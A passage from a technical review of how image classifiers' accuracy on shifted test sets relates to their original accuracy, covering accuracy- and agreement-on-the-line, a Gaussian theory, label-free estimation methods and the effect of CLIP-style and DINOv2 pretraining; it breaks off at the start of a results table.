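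In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) fitted such a line to 50 ImageNet networks and found a slope of 0.946 and an offset of −0.309 for ImageNetV2. ResNet-101 scores 76.2% on ImageNet, which is 0.713 probits. For ImageNetV2, the line gives 0.946 × 0.713 − 0.309 = 0.365 probits, or about 64.3%, which matches the network's measured score.

The conjecture is much stronger than the classical bound, which only limits how far apart the two accuracies can be. That bound gives a precise prediction only when the accuracies are almost equal. If the conjecture holds, even a gap of 12 points can be predictable to within one point.

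### What robustness training achieved

Taori and colleagues tested whether methods for making networks robust lift them above the line. Their 204 ImageNet networks included 78 standard ones, 86 with some robustness method, and 30 trained on far more data than the usual ImageNet training set. The robustness methods included adversarial training, special alterations to the training images, and changes to the networks' design.

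The lines through the standard networks fitted well. R², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that a line accounts for, rounded to 1.00 on ImageNetV2 and was 0.95 on both ObjectNet and the single frames from ImageNet-Vid. It was 0.83 on the frames from YouTube-BB, whose classes match ImageNet's less well.

On these tests, the robustness methods gave little or no effective robustness. Across the non-standard networks, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions such as noise and blur. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Robustness to some individual corruptions, such as changes in brightness, was a better predictor, but training networks on those corruptions did not make them much more robust to new photographs.

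More training data was the main exception, and its effect was small and uneven. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the line, and several trained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 points above it. EfficientNet-L2, which used Google's internal collection of 300 million images, was 1.1 points above the line, losing 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the predicted 8.6. But a ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million images was 0.23 points below the line.

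Taori and colleagues tested whether quantity alone matters by training networks on random subsets of ImageNet. In some runs they kept between half and one thirty-second of the pictures in each class, and in others they kept only 500, 250 or 125 of the classes. Accuracy changed, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not. This suggests that more pictures of the same kind only move a network along the line, and that any further benefit comes from adding different pictures. However, all of these training sets were smaller than ImageNet, so the experiment cannot rule out a benefit from quantity at much larger scales.

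The claim that few interventions help is weaker for large changes of style. On ImageNet-R, the collection of paintings, toys and other renditions, combining the augmentation methods DeepAugment and AugMix put a network 11.2 points above the line. One adversarially trained network was 22.7 points above the line and 5.7 points more accurate on the renditions than its counterpart without adversarial training. Networks trained with extra data were as much as 29.1 points above the line.

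ImageNet-A, the set of photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, does not follow a single line either. Networks with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it. Above that level, each extra point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted separate lines on either side of ResNet-50. They saw a similar jump on Swag, a test of commonsense reasoning whose makers also filtered the questions against existing models. The best model scored 59% when Swag appeared, and a new model, BERT, scored 86% two months later.

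### The pattern across 3,000 models

Taori and colleagues studied only ImageNet classifiers. Miller and colleagues extended the comparison to other tasks, with more than 3,000 trained models and 100,000 test evaluations. For each pair of distributions they followed the same three steps:

1. Train many models independently on the reference distribution, varying the type of model, the settings and the amount of data.
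2. Test every model on held-out data from that distribution and on the shifted data.
3. Plot the two accuracies against each other on probit axes and fit a line.

| Reference data | Shifted data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from ImageNet pictures | 0.991 | 949 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
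| Rendered household objects | New lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| Camera traps, pretrained models | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| Camera traps, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

Within each task, a wide range of models followed the same line. On CIFAR-10, these included decades-old methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by finding the most similar training pictures, and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. These methods are much less accurate than neural networks, but their accuracy on the shifted pictures was about what the networks' line predicts.

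Miller and colleagues then changed one thing at a time for models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.2, another attempt to recreate the original test set. They varied the models' size and training settings, tested them after every pass through the training data, and trained on random subsets of 1% to 80% of the images. The models stayed on the original line each time, with an R² of 0.99. A half-trained network can therefore have the same accuracy on both test sets as one fully trained on little data. The linear relationship also held under these changes for satellite images, the rendered objects, CINIC-10 and foggy versions of CIFAR-10.

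R² can make a fit look closer than it is, because it depends on how widely the models' accuracies are spread. Suppose models typically fall 0.05 probits from the line, which is about 2 points near 50% accuracy. If their OOD scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 probits, R² is 0.996. If the standard deviation is only 0.2 probits, the same errors give an R² of 0.94. A test that includes very weak models will tend to show a high R², even if the line is too imprecise to rank two strong ones. For camera-trap models trained from scratch, an R² of 0.536 means the line leaves almost half of the variation unexplained.

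### A recent network design

A new kind of network provides a way to test the finding that architecture only moves models along the line. In *Benefit of Structured Representations*, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026) modified ConvNeXt, a standard image network, to make it equivariant to quarter turns, which means that rotating a picture by 90 degrees rearranges the network's internal features in a fixed, known way. The modified network has about a sixth as many parameters as the original, but when trained from scratch it was on average 10.3 points more accurate across nine datasets.

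It was also more accurate on shifted data. The table gives its lead, in percentage points, on that data and on validation data from the original source.

| Training data | Shifted data | Lead on original source | Lead on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Pets | Tsinghua Dogs | 15.22 | 15.26 |
| PCam tissue patches | Camelyon17 tissue slides | 1.84 | 2.25 |
| SUN397 scenes | Places365 scenes | 2.74 | 1.49 |

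Hölzl and colleagues present the new design's leads on shifted data as evidence that it does not merely memorise its training set. The results support that conclusion, but they do not show any extra robustness to shift. The lead on new data is about the same as the original lead for pets and smaller for scenes. It is 0.4 points larger for tissue, but the networks' validation scores on tissue vary by about that much between training runs. One would expect these results if the new design moved the network along a line relating original and shifted accuracy, but they cannot prove it because Hölzl and colleagues did not fit a line to other models.

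Pretraining on ImageNet reversed the result on both kinds of data. After fine-tuning, the ordinary ConvNeXt was 2.8 points more accurate on average across the nine datasets, and the pretrained version was 4.45 points more accurate on ImageNetV2.

### Shifts and models that do not follow a line

Miller and colleagues also report clear exceptions. The most striking is a task in which models decide whether a small patch of tissue contains a tumour. The shifted slides come from a hospital that supplied no training data and that stains and scans its slides differently. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95%, so a hospital could not rely on ID accuracy to choose between these models.

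Random differences between training runs do not explain the scatter, since it remained after Miller and colleagues averaged ten runs of each model. Pretraining on ImageNet did not reduce the scatter. Strong augmentation of the training images reduced it considerably but did not remove it.

One possible cause is that patches from the same slide or hospital look alike. A model may get large groups of them right or wrong together, so a test set of thousands of patches contains far fewer independent cases. Miller and colleagues imitated this on CIFAR-10 by making many altered copies of a small number of pictures. OOD accuracy varied much more when the test set consisted of such copies than when the training set did. This makes the explanation plausible, but they did not show that it accounts for the results on real slides.

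Another exception arose when Miller and colleagues synthetically altered CIFAR-10 pictures by adding random noise of equal strength in every direction, and R² fell to 0.44. This is surprising because the noise is mathematically simple, while foggy pictures and new collections of photographs give almost perfect linear fits.

One can also easily build a model that deliberately departs from the line. The best CIFAR-10 network in the 2019 experiment scored 98.4% on the old test and 95.5% on the new one. If random guesses among the ten classes replace half of its answers, its accuracy falls to 54.2% and 52.8%. The line that Baek and colleagues fitted to CIFAR-10.1, with slope 0.842 and offset −0.216, predicts 44.9% at that ID accuracy. The altered network is therefore about 8 points above the line, although no one would want to use it. Miller and colleagues mention this construction to explain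 why their conjecture cannot cover all possible models. They would like to extend it to all "useful" models trained only on the original data, but they have not found a precise way to say what that means.

They also reject the conclusion that researchers should work only on in-distribution accuracy. Under some shifts, accuracies on the two distributions are not linearly related, and pretrained models sometimes deviate from the linear trend that other models follow.

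### A Gaussian model of the line

Miller and colleagues prove that a line must appear in a simple artificial setting. Each example is a list of *d* numbers and belongs to one of two equally common classes. The examples in each class follow a normal distribution, centred at μ for one class and −μ for the other, with the same standard deviation σ in every direction.

The shift changes the centre and the scatter:

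new centre = αμ + βΔ, and new standard deviation = γσ.

The number α changes the distance between the classes, and γ changes how widely the examples scatter. Δ is a random vector of length 1, and β is the distance the centre moves in that direction.

The models are linear classifiers. Each has a list of weights θ, multiplies every number in the example by its weight, adds the results and chooses a class by the sign of the total. On the original data, such a classifier has accuracy Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)), where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. In probits, its ID accuracy is therefore θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖). Substituting the new centre and standard deviation gives

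OOD probit = (α/γ) × ID probit + (β/(γσ)) × cos(θ, Δ),

where cos(θ, Δ) is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the direction of the shift.

The slope α/γ is the same for every classifier. Only the last term depends on the classifier in any other way, and with many dimensions it is usually tiny, because a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction fixed beforehand. With probability at least 1 − δ, the last term is no larger than

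(β/(γσ)) × √(2 ln(2/δ) / *d*).

The possible error is thus inversely proportional to the square root of the number of dimensions. Miller and colleagues simulated a shift with α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and *d* = 100,000. If σ is 1, the error stays below about 0.004 probits with 95% probability, or roughly 0.1 percentage points for a model with about 80% OOD accuracy. With only 100 dimensions, the limit would be 0.14 probits, or almost 4 points.

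In this simulation the slope is 0.7. A model with 90% ID accuracy is at 1.28 probits, and 0.7 × 1.28 = 0.90, which converts to an OOD accuracy of about 81.5%. A model with 60% ID accuracy falls to 57.0%, and one with 99% falls to 94.8%. The gap is 3.0 points at 60% ID accuracy, 8.5 at 90% and 4.2 at 99%, even though all three models follow the same rule.

The proof requires θ to be independent of Δ, meaning that the training data contain no information about the direction of the shift. Pretraining on other data can break this condition. Suppose the pretraining data include examples already shifted in direction Δ, and the classifier's weights have a cosine of 0.5 with Δ. The last term then adds 0.25 probits in the simulated shift, and the model with 90% ID accuracy scores 87.4% on the new data instead of 81.5%. This model is above the line because its training data included information about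 the shift that the other models' data lacked. An adversary who knows the models and chooses Δ to lower their accuracy breaks the same condition.

The line can also disappear if the scatter differs between directions. Let Σ be the covariance matrix, which describes how much the data vary in each direction and how the variations are related. ID accuracy in probits is now θ·μ / √(θᵀΣθ). Adding noise of variance *s*² equally in every direction changes it to

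θ·μ / √(θᵀΣθ + *s*²‖θ‖²).

The added term lowers accuracy most for classifiers that rely on directions in which the original data varied little, so two classifiers with the same ID accuracy can lose different amounts. In this setting, ridge regularisation, a robustness method that penalises large weights, does reduce the accuracy loss. But if the noise has the same covariance as the data, it multiplies θᵀΣθ by the same factor for every classifier, and the linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy returns.

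Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. Noise that matched the covariance of the images gave an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.44 for noise of equal strength in every direction. This is good evidence that the covariance of the noise matters for real networks, as a simple theory predicted.

The theory explains less about natural shifts. It does not identify which feature of CIFAR-10.2 or CINIC-10 produces the straight lines. Its line must also pass through the point where both accuracies are 50%, but according to Baek and colleagues' fit, a model with 50% accuracy on ImageNet scores only about 38% on ImageNetV2. The proof covers only linear classifiers, although nearest neighbours and random features, a nonlinear method, also followed the line in the simulation.

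### Models that make the same mistakes

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, explain the linear trend without assuming anything about the shape of the data. They start from the observation that image classifiers tend to succeed and fail on the same pictures. If two models with accuracies of 60% and 80% made mistakes independently, only the weaker one would be right on 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% of pictures. Mania and Sra call this share the dominance probability, and they measured it for every pair among the 66 ImageNet models in the 2019 experiment. It was below 9% for all pairs and below 5% for 76% of them, and it was smaller for pairs with a larger gap in accuracy.

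A hypothetical example with three models shows why this leads to a line. Their accuracies are 60%, 70% and 80%, and each model gets right everything that the weaker ones do. All three are therefore right on 60% of the pictures, only the two better models are right on another 10%, and only the best is right on another 10%. If the shift changes these shares to 50%, 8% and 8%, the new accuracies are 50%, 58% and 66%, which lie on a straight line. If the shares become 50%, 10% and 6%, the middle model scores 60%, which is 2 points above the line between the other two.

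The middle model can therefore be far from the line only if the shift affects the two groups of 10% very differently. Mania and Sra measured how much such groups changed in size between ImageNet and ImageNetV2. Apart from allowances of less than a percentage point, none shrank by more than 31% or grew by more than 38%. A group of 10% would thus end up between 6.9% and 13.8%. The middle model would then miss the line by at most half the difference, or about 3.5 points, and the allowances raise this limit to 5.5 points.

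Both conditions are necessary. If the shift could be any size, the three shares could become 50%, 40% and 0%. The new accuracies would then be 50%, 90% and 90%, and the middle model would be 20 points from the line. Mania and Sra also construct a case in which the shift is as limited as the one to ImageNetV2 but the three models make independent mistakes. The new accuracies are 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, so the middle model is now the worst of the three and is 16.3 points from the line.

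This account explains why models do not fall far from a line, but not why they are as close to it as they are. The 66 models range from 21% to 83% accuracy, and over that range Mania and Sra's formula guarantees only that some line passes within about 11 points of every model. Even this assumes that the stronger model of each pair is right wherever the weaker one is, which is only roughly true. The account also does not explain why networks with different designs make such similar mistakes.

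As long as new models mostly add correct answers to those of older models, they are likely to stay near the line on moderate shifts. A more robust model would probably have to get a different set of pictures right, but a model that did so might just as easily fall below the line as rise above it.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

One can use a reliable line to predict a model's accuracy on new data. But fitting the line normally requires labels for that data, and anyone who has those labels can measure the accuracy directly. Baek and colleagues avoided this problem by studying agreement, which is how often a pair of networks give the same answer. Measuring agreement requires no labels.

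Baek and colleagues measured agreement and accuracy for hundreds of networks on more than 20 distribution shifts. When the networks' in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracies followed a straight line, so did the ID and OOD agreement between pairs of networks, and the two lines had almost the same slope and offset. When accuracy did not follow a line, agreement did not either. They named this pattern agreement on the line.

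| Shifted data | Accuracy: slope | Offset | R² | Agreement: slope | Offset | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946 | −0.309 | 0.997 | 0.972 | −0.274 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | −0.287 | 0.999 | 0.839 | −0.226 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | 0.952 | −0.163 | 0.998 | 0.954 | −0.121 | 0.995 |
| Camera traps | 0.700 | −0.037 | 0.738 | 0.411 | −0.094 | 0.424 |
| Tissue slides | 0.373 | 0.046 | 0.263 | 0.381 | 0.075 | 0.226 |

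To estimate a network's OOD accuracy, one runs several networks on held-out data from the original source and on unlabelled new data, calculates how often each pair agrees on each dataset, and fits a line to these agreement rates on the probit scale. If the line fits well, one applies it to the network's ID accuracy. For ResNet-101 on ImageNetV2, this gives 0.972 × 0.713 − 0.274 = 0.419 probits, or 66.2%, which is about 2 points above the true accuracy of 64.3%.

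Baek and colleagues report an average error of at most 2 percentage points on datasets where agreement follows a line. On the three shifts in the table with a good fit, the agreement line is slightly higher than the accuracy line, so using it directly somewhat overestimates accuracy. The difference in slope was statistically significant only for CIFAR-10.2. On camera traps and tissue slides, the low R² is a sign that the estimate should not be trusted. Checking R² also requires no labels, so it is useful to someone who does not know whether a new shift resembles ImageNetV2 or the tissue slides.

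No one has fully explained why the lines match. Two networks could agree on a wrong answer, so agreement could overstate their accuracy. The match also seems specific to neural networks. Agreement between pairs of random forests or nearest-neighbour models often follows a line, but its slope and offset differ from those of the line for accuracy.

Estimates of accuracy based on agreement can also be too high for pretrained models. In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024), Saxena, Kim and colleagues examined lightly fine-tuned copies of a single pretrained model. Such copies can remain so alike that they keep agreeing on new data even when they are wrong, so their agreement falls too little to reflect the loss of accuracy.

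Saxena and colleagues tried three ways of making the copies differ. They started the final layer, which turns the model's internal features into an answer, from different random values, shuffled the order of the training examples, or gave each copy a different random tenth of the training data. The table shows the average error of the resulting estimates as a percentage of the true score.

| Shifted data | Random final layer | Shuffled order | Different data |
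|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures | 14.6% | 37.0% | 35.9% |
| Questions about Amazon reviews | 6.3% | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Questions about Reddit posts | 3.5% | 9.6% | 13.9% |
| SNLI, sentence pairs | 11.7% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

Only the random final layer reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. Even then, an error of 14.6% is large, equal to about 10 points for a model with a true accuracy of 70%. The language models in the table, GPT2-Medium and OPT-125M, are also very small by current standards.

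Saxena and colleagues also combined models with different pretraining. On language tasks, these models followed common lines for accuracy and agreement. For images, the researchers cite earlier findings that models pretrained on different datasets can differ in OOD accuracy at the same ID accuracy, so a single line may not fit them all.

### Ranking models without any new data

In STAMP, a method from 2026, the user does not even need unlabelled examples of the shifted data. Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, compare a model's outputs on pairs of familiar pictures. Some pairs should mean much the same thing, such as two X-rays of one patient or two photographs of the same ImageNet class. The other pairs are random. The score is

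STAMP = 1 − (average squared difference on matched pairs) / (average squared difference on random pairs).

If, by this measure, a model's outputs differ by 0.1 on matched pairs and 0.5 on random pairs, its score is 0.8. A high score means the outputs depend mostly on what the picture shows and less on incidental details such as the camera angle.

Mahbub and Biswas tested 44 chest X-ray models on images from other hospitals. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a random patient with a disease a higher score than a random patient without it. On three of the four external datasets, the rank correlation between STAMP and AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 means identical rankings. On the fourth, which covers only pneumonia, the correlation was 0.31, or 0.66 when they calculated STAMP from the pneumonia output alone.

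Anyone with labels for the original hospital's data could rank the X-ray models just as well by their ordinary AUROC on that data, which had an average rank correlation of 0.727 across the four datasets, compared with 0.715 for STAMP. This is what one would expect if ID and OOD performance rise together. The agreement method's correlation was only 0.320. Many of the 44 models differ in their pretraining, and some are frozen networks with a newly trained final layer, so they may not all fall on one line.

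For 27 ImageNet models, STAMP appears to provide information about OOD accuracy that ID accuracy does not. Its rank correlation with accuracy was 0.984 on ObjectNet and at least 0.905 on four other shifts. After Mahbub and Biswas controlled for ImageNet accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.66 and 0.95. If ID accuracy completely determined OOD accuracy, STAMP would have nothing left to predict. But a high correlation does not mean that the variation ID accuracy leaves unexplained is large. STAMP ranks models without estimating how many points each will lose, so it could order them almost perfectly by their distance from the line relating ID to OOD accuracy even if that distance was only a point or two.

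## The view that broad pretraining reduces the loss

Most of the models on the lines described so far learned from one collection of pictures, such as ImageNet or CIFAR-10. Some researchers think these lines mainly reflect how narrow those collections are. Hundreds of millions of varied pictures cover many more styles, backgrounds and camera angles, so a model pretrained on them should depend less on patterns that hold in only one dataset. On this view, it should lose less accuracy on shifted pictures than an ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy.

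This view is compatible with much of the earlier evidence. Models trained on the same data may well fall on one line, and proponents claim that models trained on broader data fall on a higher one. A result from CLIP led many researchers to take the view seriously.

### How CLIP learns and classifies

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built CLIP's training set by searching the web for pictures whose accompanying text contained one of 500,000 queries, mostly common words or article titles from English Wikipedia. They kept at most 20,000 picture-text pairs per query to prevent popular subjects from dominating the set.

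CLIP consists of two networks, one for pictures and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists for a picture and its own caption point in similar directions. At every step, the program takes 32,768 pairs and calculates the cosine similarity between each picture and each caption, multiplied by a learned scale factor. If *s*ᵢⱼ is the result for picture *i* and caption *j*, the loss for picture *i* is

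−ln( exp(*s*ᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) ).

The fraction is the probability that CLIP gives to the right caption among all the captions in the batch. In a batch of three pairs, a picture might score 4 with its own caption and 1 and 0 with the others. The probability is 54.6 / (54.6 + 2.7 + 1) = 94%, and the loss is 0.07. The program also calculates the loss from captions to pictures, and training lowers the average of the two losses.

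Radford and colleagues had first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption. It learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a network that predicted the words in no particular order, and switching from that to the matching task made training another four times as efficient.

CLIP classifies a picture zero-shot by comparing it with a short text for each class, such as "A photo of a goldfish", and choosing the most similar text. The wording matters because a class name on its own can be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds. Putting the name in a sentence raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging over 80 sentences added another 3.5 points.

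The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. On 16 of 27 datasets, zero-shot CLIP beat a simple classifier trained on the dataset's own labels using ResNet-50 features. It did poorly on some specialised tasks, including satellite images, lymph-node tumours, traffic signs and counting. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, report a similar pattern for several zero-shot models, which did well on simple datasets even under shift but much worse on complex real-world ones.

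### Two models with the same ImageNet score

A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet also scores 76.2% there, so Radford and colleagues could compare the two models without correcting for ImageNet accuracy.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | CLIP's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
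| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

The two models have the same ID accuracy, so any baseline predicts the same OOD accuracy for both. CLIP's lead in OOD accuracy therefore equals its lead in effective robustness. CLIP is about 5.8 points above the baseline on ImageNetV2, because the ResNet-101 is almost exactly on it.

The lead is smallest on ImageNetV2, which most resembles ImageNet, and much larger on drawings, art and oddly placed objects. The 74-point lead on ImageNet-A is inflated because its makers chose pictures that a network much like ResNet-101 had misclassified.

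All the zero-shot CLIP models were above the line, and they reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy under shift by up to 75%. Radford and colleagues suggested this may be because a model that never trained on ImageNet cannot exploit patterns that hold only in ImageNet, although it can still exploit those that its own training data share with the test set. They did not consider this proven, since CLIP also differed from earlier models in its data and its use of language. Much of the advantage disappeared when they trained a classifier on CLIP's features with ImageNet labels.

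The advantage also seems specific to natural shifts. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP generally did no better than standard models under the other kinds of shift in its benchmark. On ImageNetV2, the CLIP models had positive effective robustness but were no more accurate than their standard counterparts.

### Which part of CLIP's training mattered

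Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the source of its pictures, language in training, language prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss (the matching formula above).

To isolate the effect of language, the researchers needed pictures with both class labels and original captions. Many ImageNet pictures came from Flickr, so they traced them back to their web addresses and recovered the titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of the training pictures. The text contained the class name for 94% of these. They then trained the same kind of image network on these pictures twice, once with the captions, using CLIP's method, and once with the class labels.

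On most shifts, both versions followed the same line, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's pretrained text network made the captioned version more accurate but did not raise its effective robustness. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also finds no effective robustness in CLIP models trained on this set of captioned ImageNet pictures. Those models typically lost more than half of their ImageNet accuracy on the shifted tests.

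Fang and colleagues next removed most of the language from YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million Flickr pictures with English captions. CLIP does rise above the line when trained on this set. They started with a network trained on the pictures alone, by matching altered copies of the same picture. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names to give 1.7 million pictures a single label each, and fine-tuned the network on those labeled pictures.

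| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average on shifted tests |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all pictures and captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Pictures alone, then labels from word searches | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The two models had similar effective robustness. Captions still helped, since the labels came from them, but the second model needed no language network.

Prompts did not explain the robustness either. In more than a hundred experiments with different prompt wordings, some moved CLIP further above the line, but only by making it less accurate. Mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Three contrastive methods that learn from ImageNet pictures alone gave little or no effective robustness.

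The remaining possible explanations are the size and source of the training set. Fang and colleagues ruled out size by citing the earlier experiments with random subsets of the training data. This is the weakest step in their argument, because CLIP was trained on far more images than any model in those experiments.

Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) provide some evidence at larger scales in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*. They tested 84 zero-shot CLIP models on ImageNet images labelled for features such as pose, background and size. On each feature, models trained on 80 million, 400 million or 2 billion images from the LAION web collection followed the same trend, while models trained on OpenAI's 400 million images followed a different one. The source of the images seemed to matter more than a 25-fold difference in their number, although the comparison used subsets of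 ImageNet rather than newly collected test sets.

The LAION models did better than the OpenAI models on unusual shapes but worse on pose and background. CLIP models as a group were more robust than ImageNet models on six of the ten features but less robust on pose and on partly visible objects.

Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution almost entirely determines CLIP's robustness, and they credit the data's diversity. Their experiments support the first claim better than the second. YFCC and ImageNet differ in many ways, and a web collection may help because it is varied or because it already contains the kinds of pictures in the tests.

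### ImageNet as the broader dataset

ImageNet is broad compared with many practical datasets. Miller and colleagues tested whether pretraining on it changes the line relating accuracy on the old data to accuracy on the new data for three other tasks. After fine-tuning, the pretrained networks were more accurate on both than networks trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10 and satellite images, they stayed on the same line as the networks trained from scratch. On camera traps, they followed a different line, which also depended on how strongly the fine-tuning penalised large weights.

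Miller and colleagues conjecture that viewpoint explains the difference. Camera traps photograph animals from a limited set of angles, while ImageNet shows objects from many, so pretraining may teach a network to recognise animals from angles missing from its camera-trap training data. Satellite images are always taken from above, so pretraining on varied angles would help less with them. The conjecture is plausible but untested, and the two tasks differ in much more than viewpoint.

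Miller and colleagues also tested ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 pictures without fine-tuning. ImageNet covers the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so they restricted the networks' predictions to those classes. These networks did not fall on the usual line and came closer to equal accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, but they were still less accurate on CIFAR-10.2. Miller and colleagues infer that part of the loss comes from training on the old distribution, and the rest from the new pictures being harder for current methods.

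Two zero-shot CLIP models were only slightly above the usual line and below the line of the zero-shot ImageNet networks. CLIP was trained on a far broader set of images, so breadth alone does not predict how far above the usual line a model is on a given shift.

### Model size and breadth of data

The largest models usually have the broadest training data, which makes it hard to separate the effect of size from the effect of data. One way to do so is to compare models of different sizes trained on the same images. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) reports scores for three sizes of DINOv2, a family of networks trained on 142 million images without labels or captions. The scores come from linear probes, in which researchers freeze each network and train only a simple classifier on top with ImageNet labels.

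| DINOv2 model | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 81.2% | 40.2% | 53.4% | 34.1% |
| Base | 83.4% | 50.5% | 63.9% | 55.5% |
| Large | 86.3% | 59.4% | 74.6% | 71.4% |

From the small to the large DINOv2 model, the accuracy gap on sketches shrinks from 41.0 to 26.9 points, and the gap on ImageNet-R shrinks from 27.8 to 11.7. Higher ImageNet accuracy would shrink these gaps even if effective robustness stayed the same. But on the probit scale, sketch accuracy rises 2.3 times as fast as ImageNet accuracy, and ImageNet-R accuracy rises 2.8 times as fast. For networks trained on ImageNet, ImageNetV2 accuracy rises only 0.946 times as fast. Unless the slopes for those networks are far steeper on sketches and ImageNet-R, the larger DINOv2 models also have higher effective robustness.

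A second family shows a similar pattern. *DINOv3* (2025) lists results for three supervised networks of increasing size that Google researchers trained on 3 to 4 billion images from an internal collection. From the smallest network to the largest, accuracy rose only from 89.0% to 89.5% on ImageNet, but from 81.3% to 83.2% on ImageNetV2 and from 69.6% to 74.3% on ObjectNet.

According to Fang and colleagues, Radford and colleagues found that size did not affect the robustness of their CLIP models. Larger models can still be further above the baseline than smaller ones in the same family if the whole family falls on one line that is above the baseline and steeper than it.

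Model size is a poor guide to performance under distribution shift when models are trained on different data. *DINOv2* (2023) compares its small network with MAE, a much larger one trained on the 1.2 million ImageNet images.

| Model | Training pictures | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, huge | ImageNet | 21.9% | 34.4% | 10.2% |
| iBOT, large | ImageNet-22k, a larger version | 38.5% | 51.0% | 41.5% |
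| DINOv2, small | 142 million | 41.2% | 53.7% | 33.5% |

The small network did better than the huge one on all three tests. Its training method was also different, and it learned partly by imitating a larger DINOv2 network, so the data may not fully explain its better results.

A network's robustness also depends on more than the pictures it sees. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* describes Proteus, a method that trains a new network to imitate DINOv2 using only ImageNet pictures. The large version scored 59.8% on sketches and 73.9% on ImageNet-R, within a point of the large DINOv2 model, but was 2.7 points behind on ImageNet-A. The new network never saw the 142 million pictures used to train DINOv2, but it copied the outputs of a network that had, so the result is still consistent with the view that broad data are the original source of the robustness.

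In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) give stronger evidence that the training method matters too. They trained CLIP-style models on a fixed set of 2.3 billion image–text pairs with roughly fixed compute, and changed the training procedure step by step. They tracked zero-shot ImageNet accuracy, as well as the average across ImageNet and the five variants in the CLIP table above.

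| Change to the training | ImageNet, points gained | Six-test average, points gained |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Different optimiser and higher learning rate | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Higher picture resolution at the end | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Different encoding of position | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Different pooling of features | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Total | 2.1 | 5.0 |

Since ImageNet is one of the six tests, the other five must have gained about 5.6 points on average. For movement along a line to explain this, each point gained on ImageNet would have to correspond to 2.7 points on the variants, but the line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2 gives only 1.1. Harder variants may have steeper lines, but Fang and colleagues probably went too far in attributing the gains almost entirely to the training distribution. Heavier cropping, colour changes and flipping of the training images also added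 2.4 points on ObjectNet.

Bolya and colleagues repeated the comparison for three model sizes. On ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, increasing model size helped more with the new procedure than with the original one, so the benefit of size depends partly on the training procedure.

Making only the text network larger can even reduce performance. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) reports that, with a base-sized image network, a giant text network averaged 37.6% over a range of zero-shot tests, compared with 38.4% for a tiny one. This was the smallest such drop among the combinations studied, and it appeared in all three training runs. The average covers many tasks besides the ImageNet variants, so it measures general performance more than robustness.

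### Current models on the ImageNet variants

The models that *DINOv3* compares, published up to August 2025, are far more accurate than CLIP was in 2021. PEcore (the main Perception Encoder model), SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP learned from pictures with text. DINOv2, DINOv3 and Web-DINO learned from pictures alone. All scores except the ResNet-101's come from linear probes.

| Model | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | A | ObjectNet |
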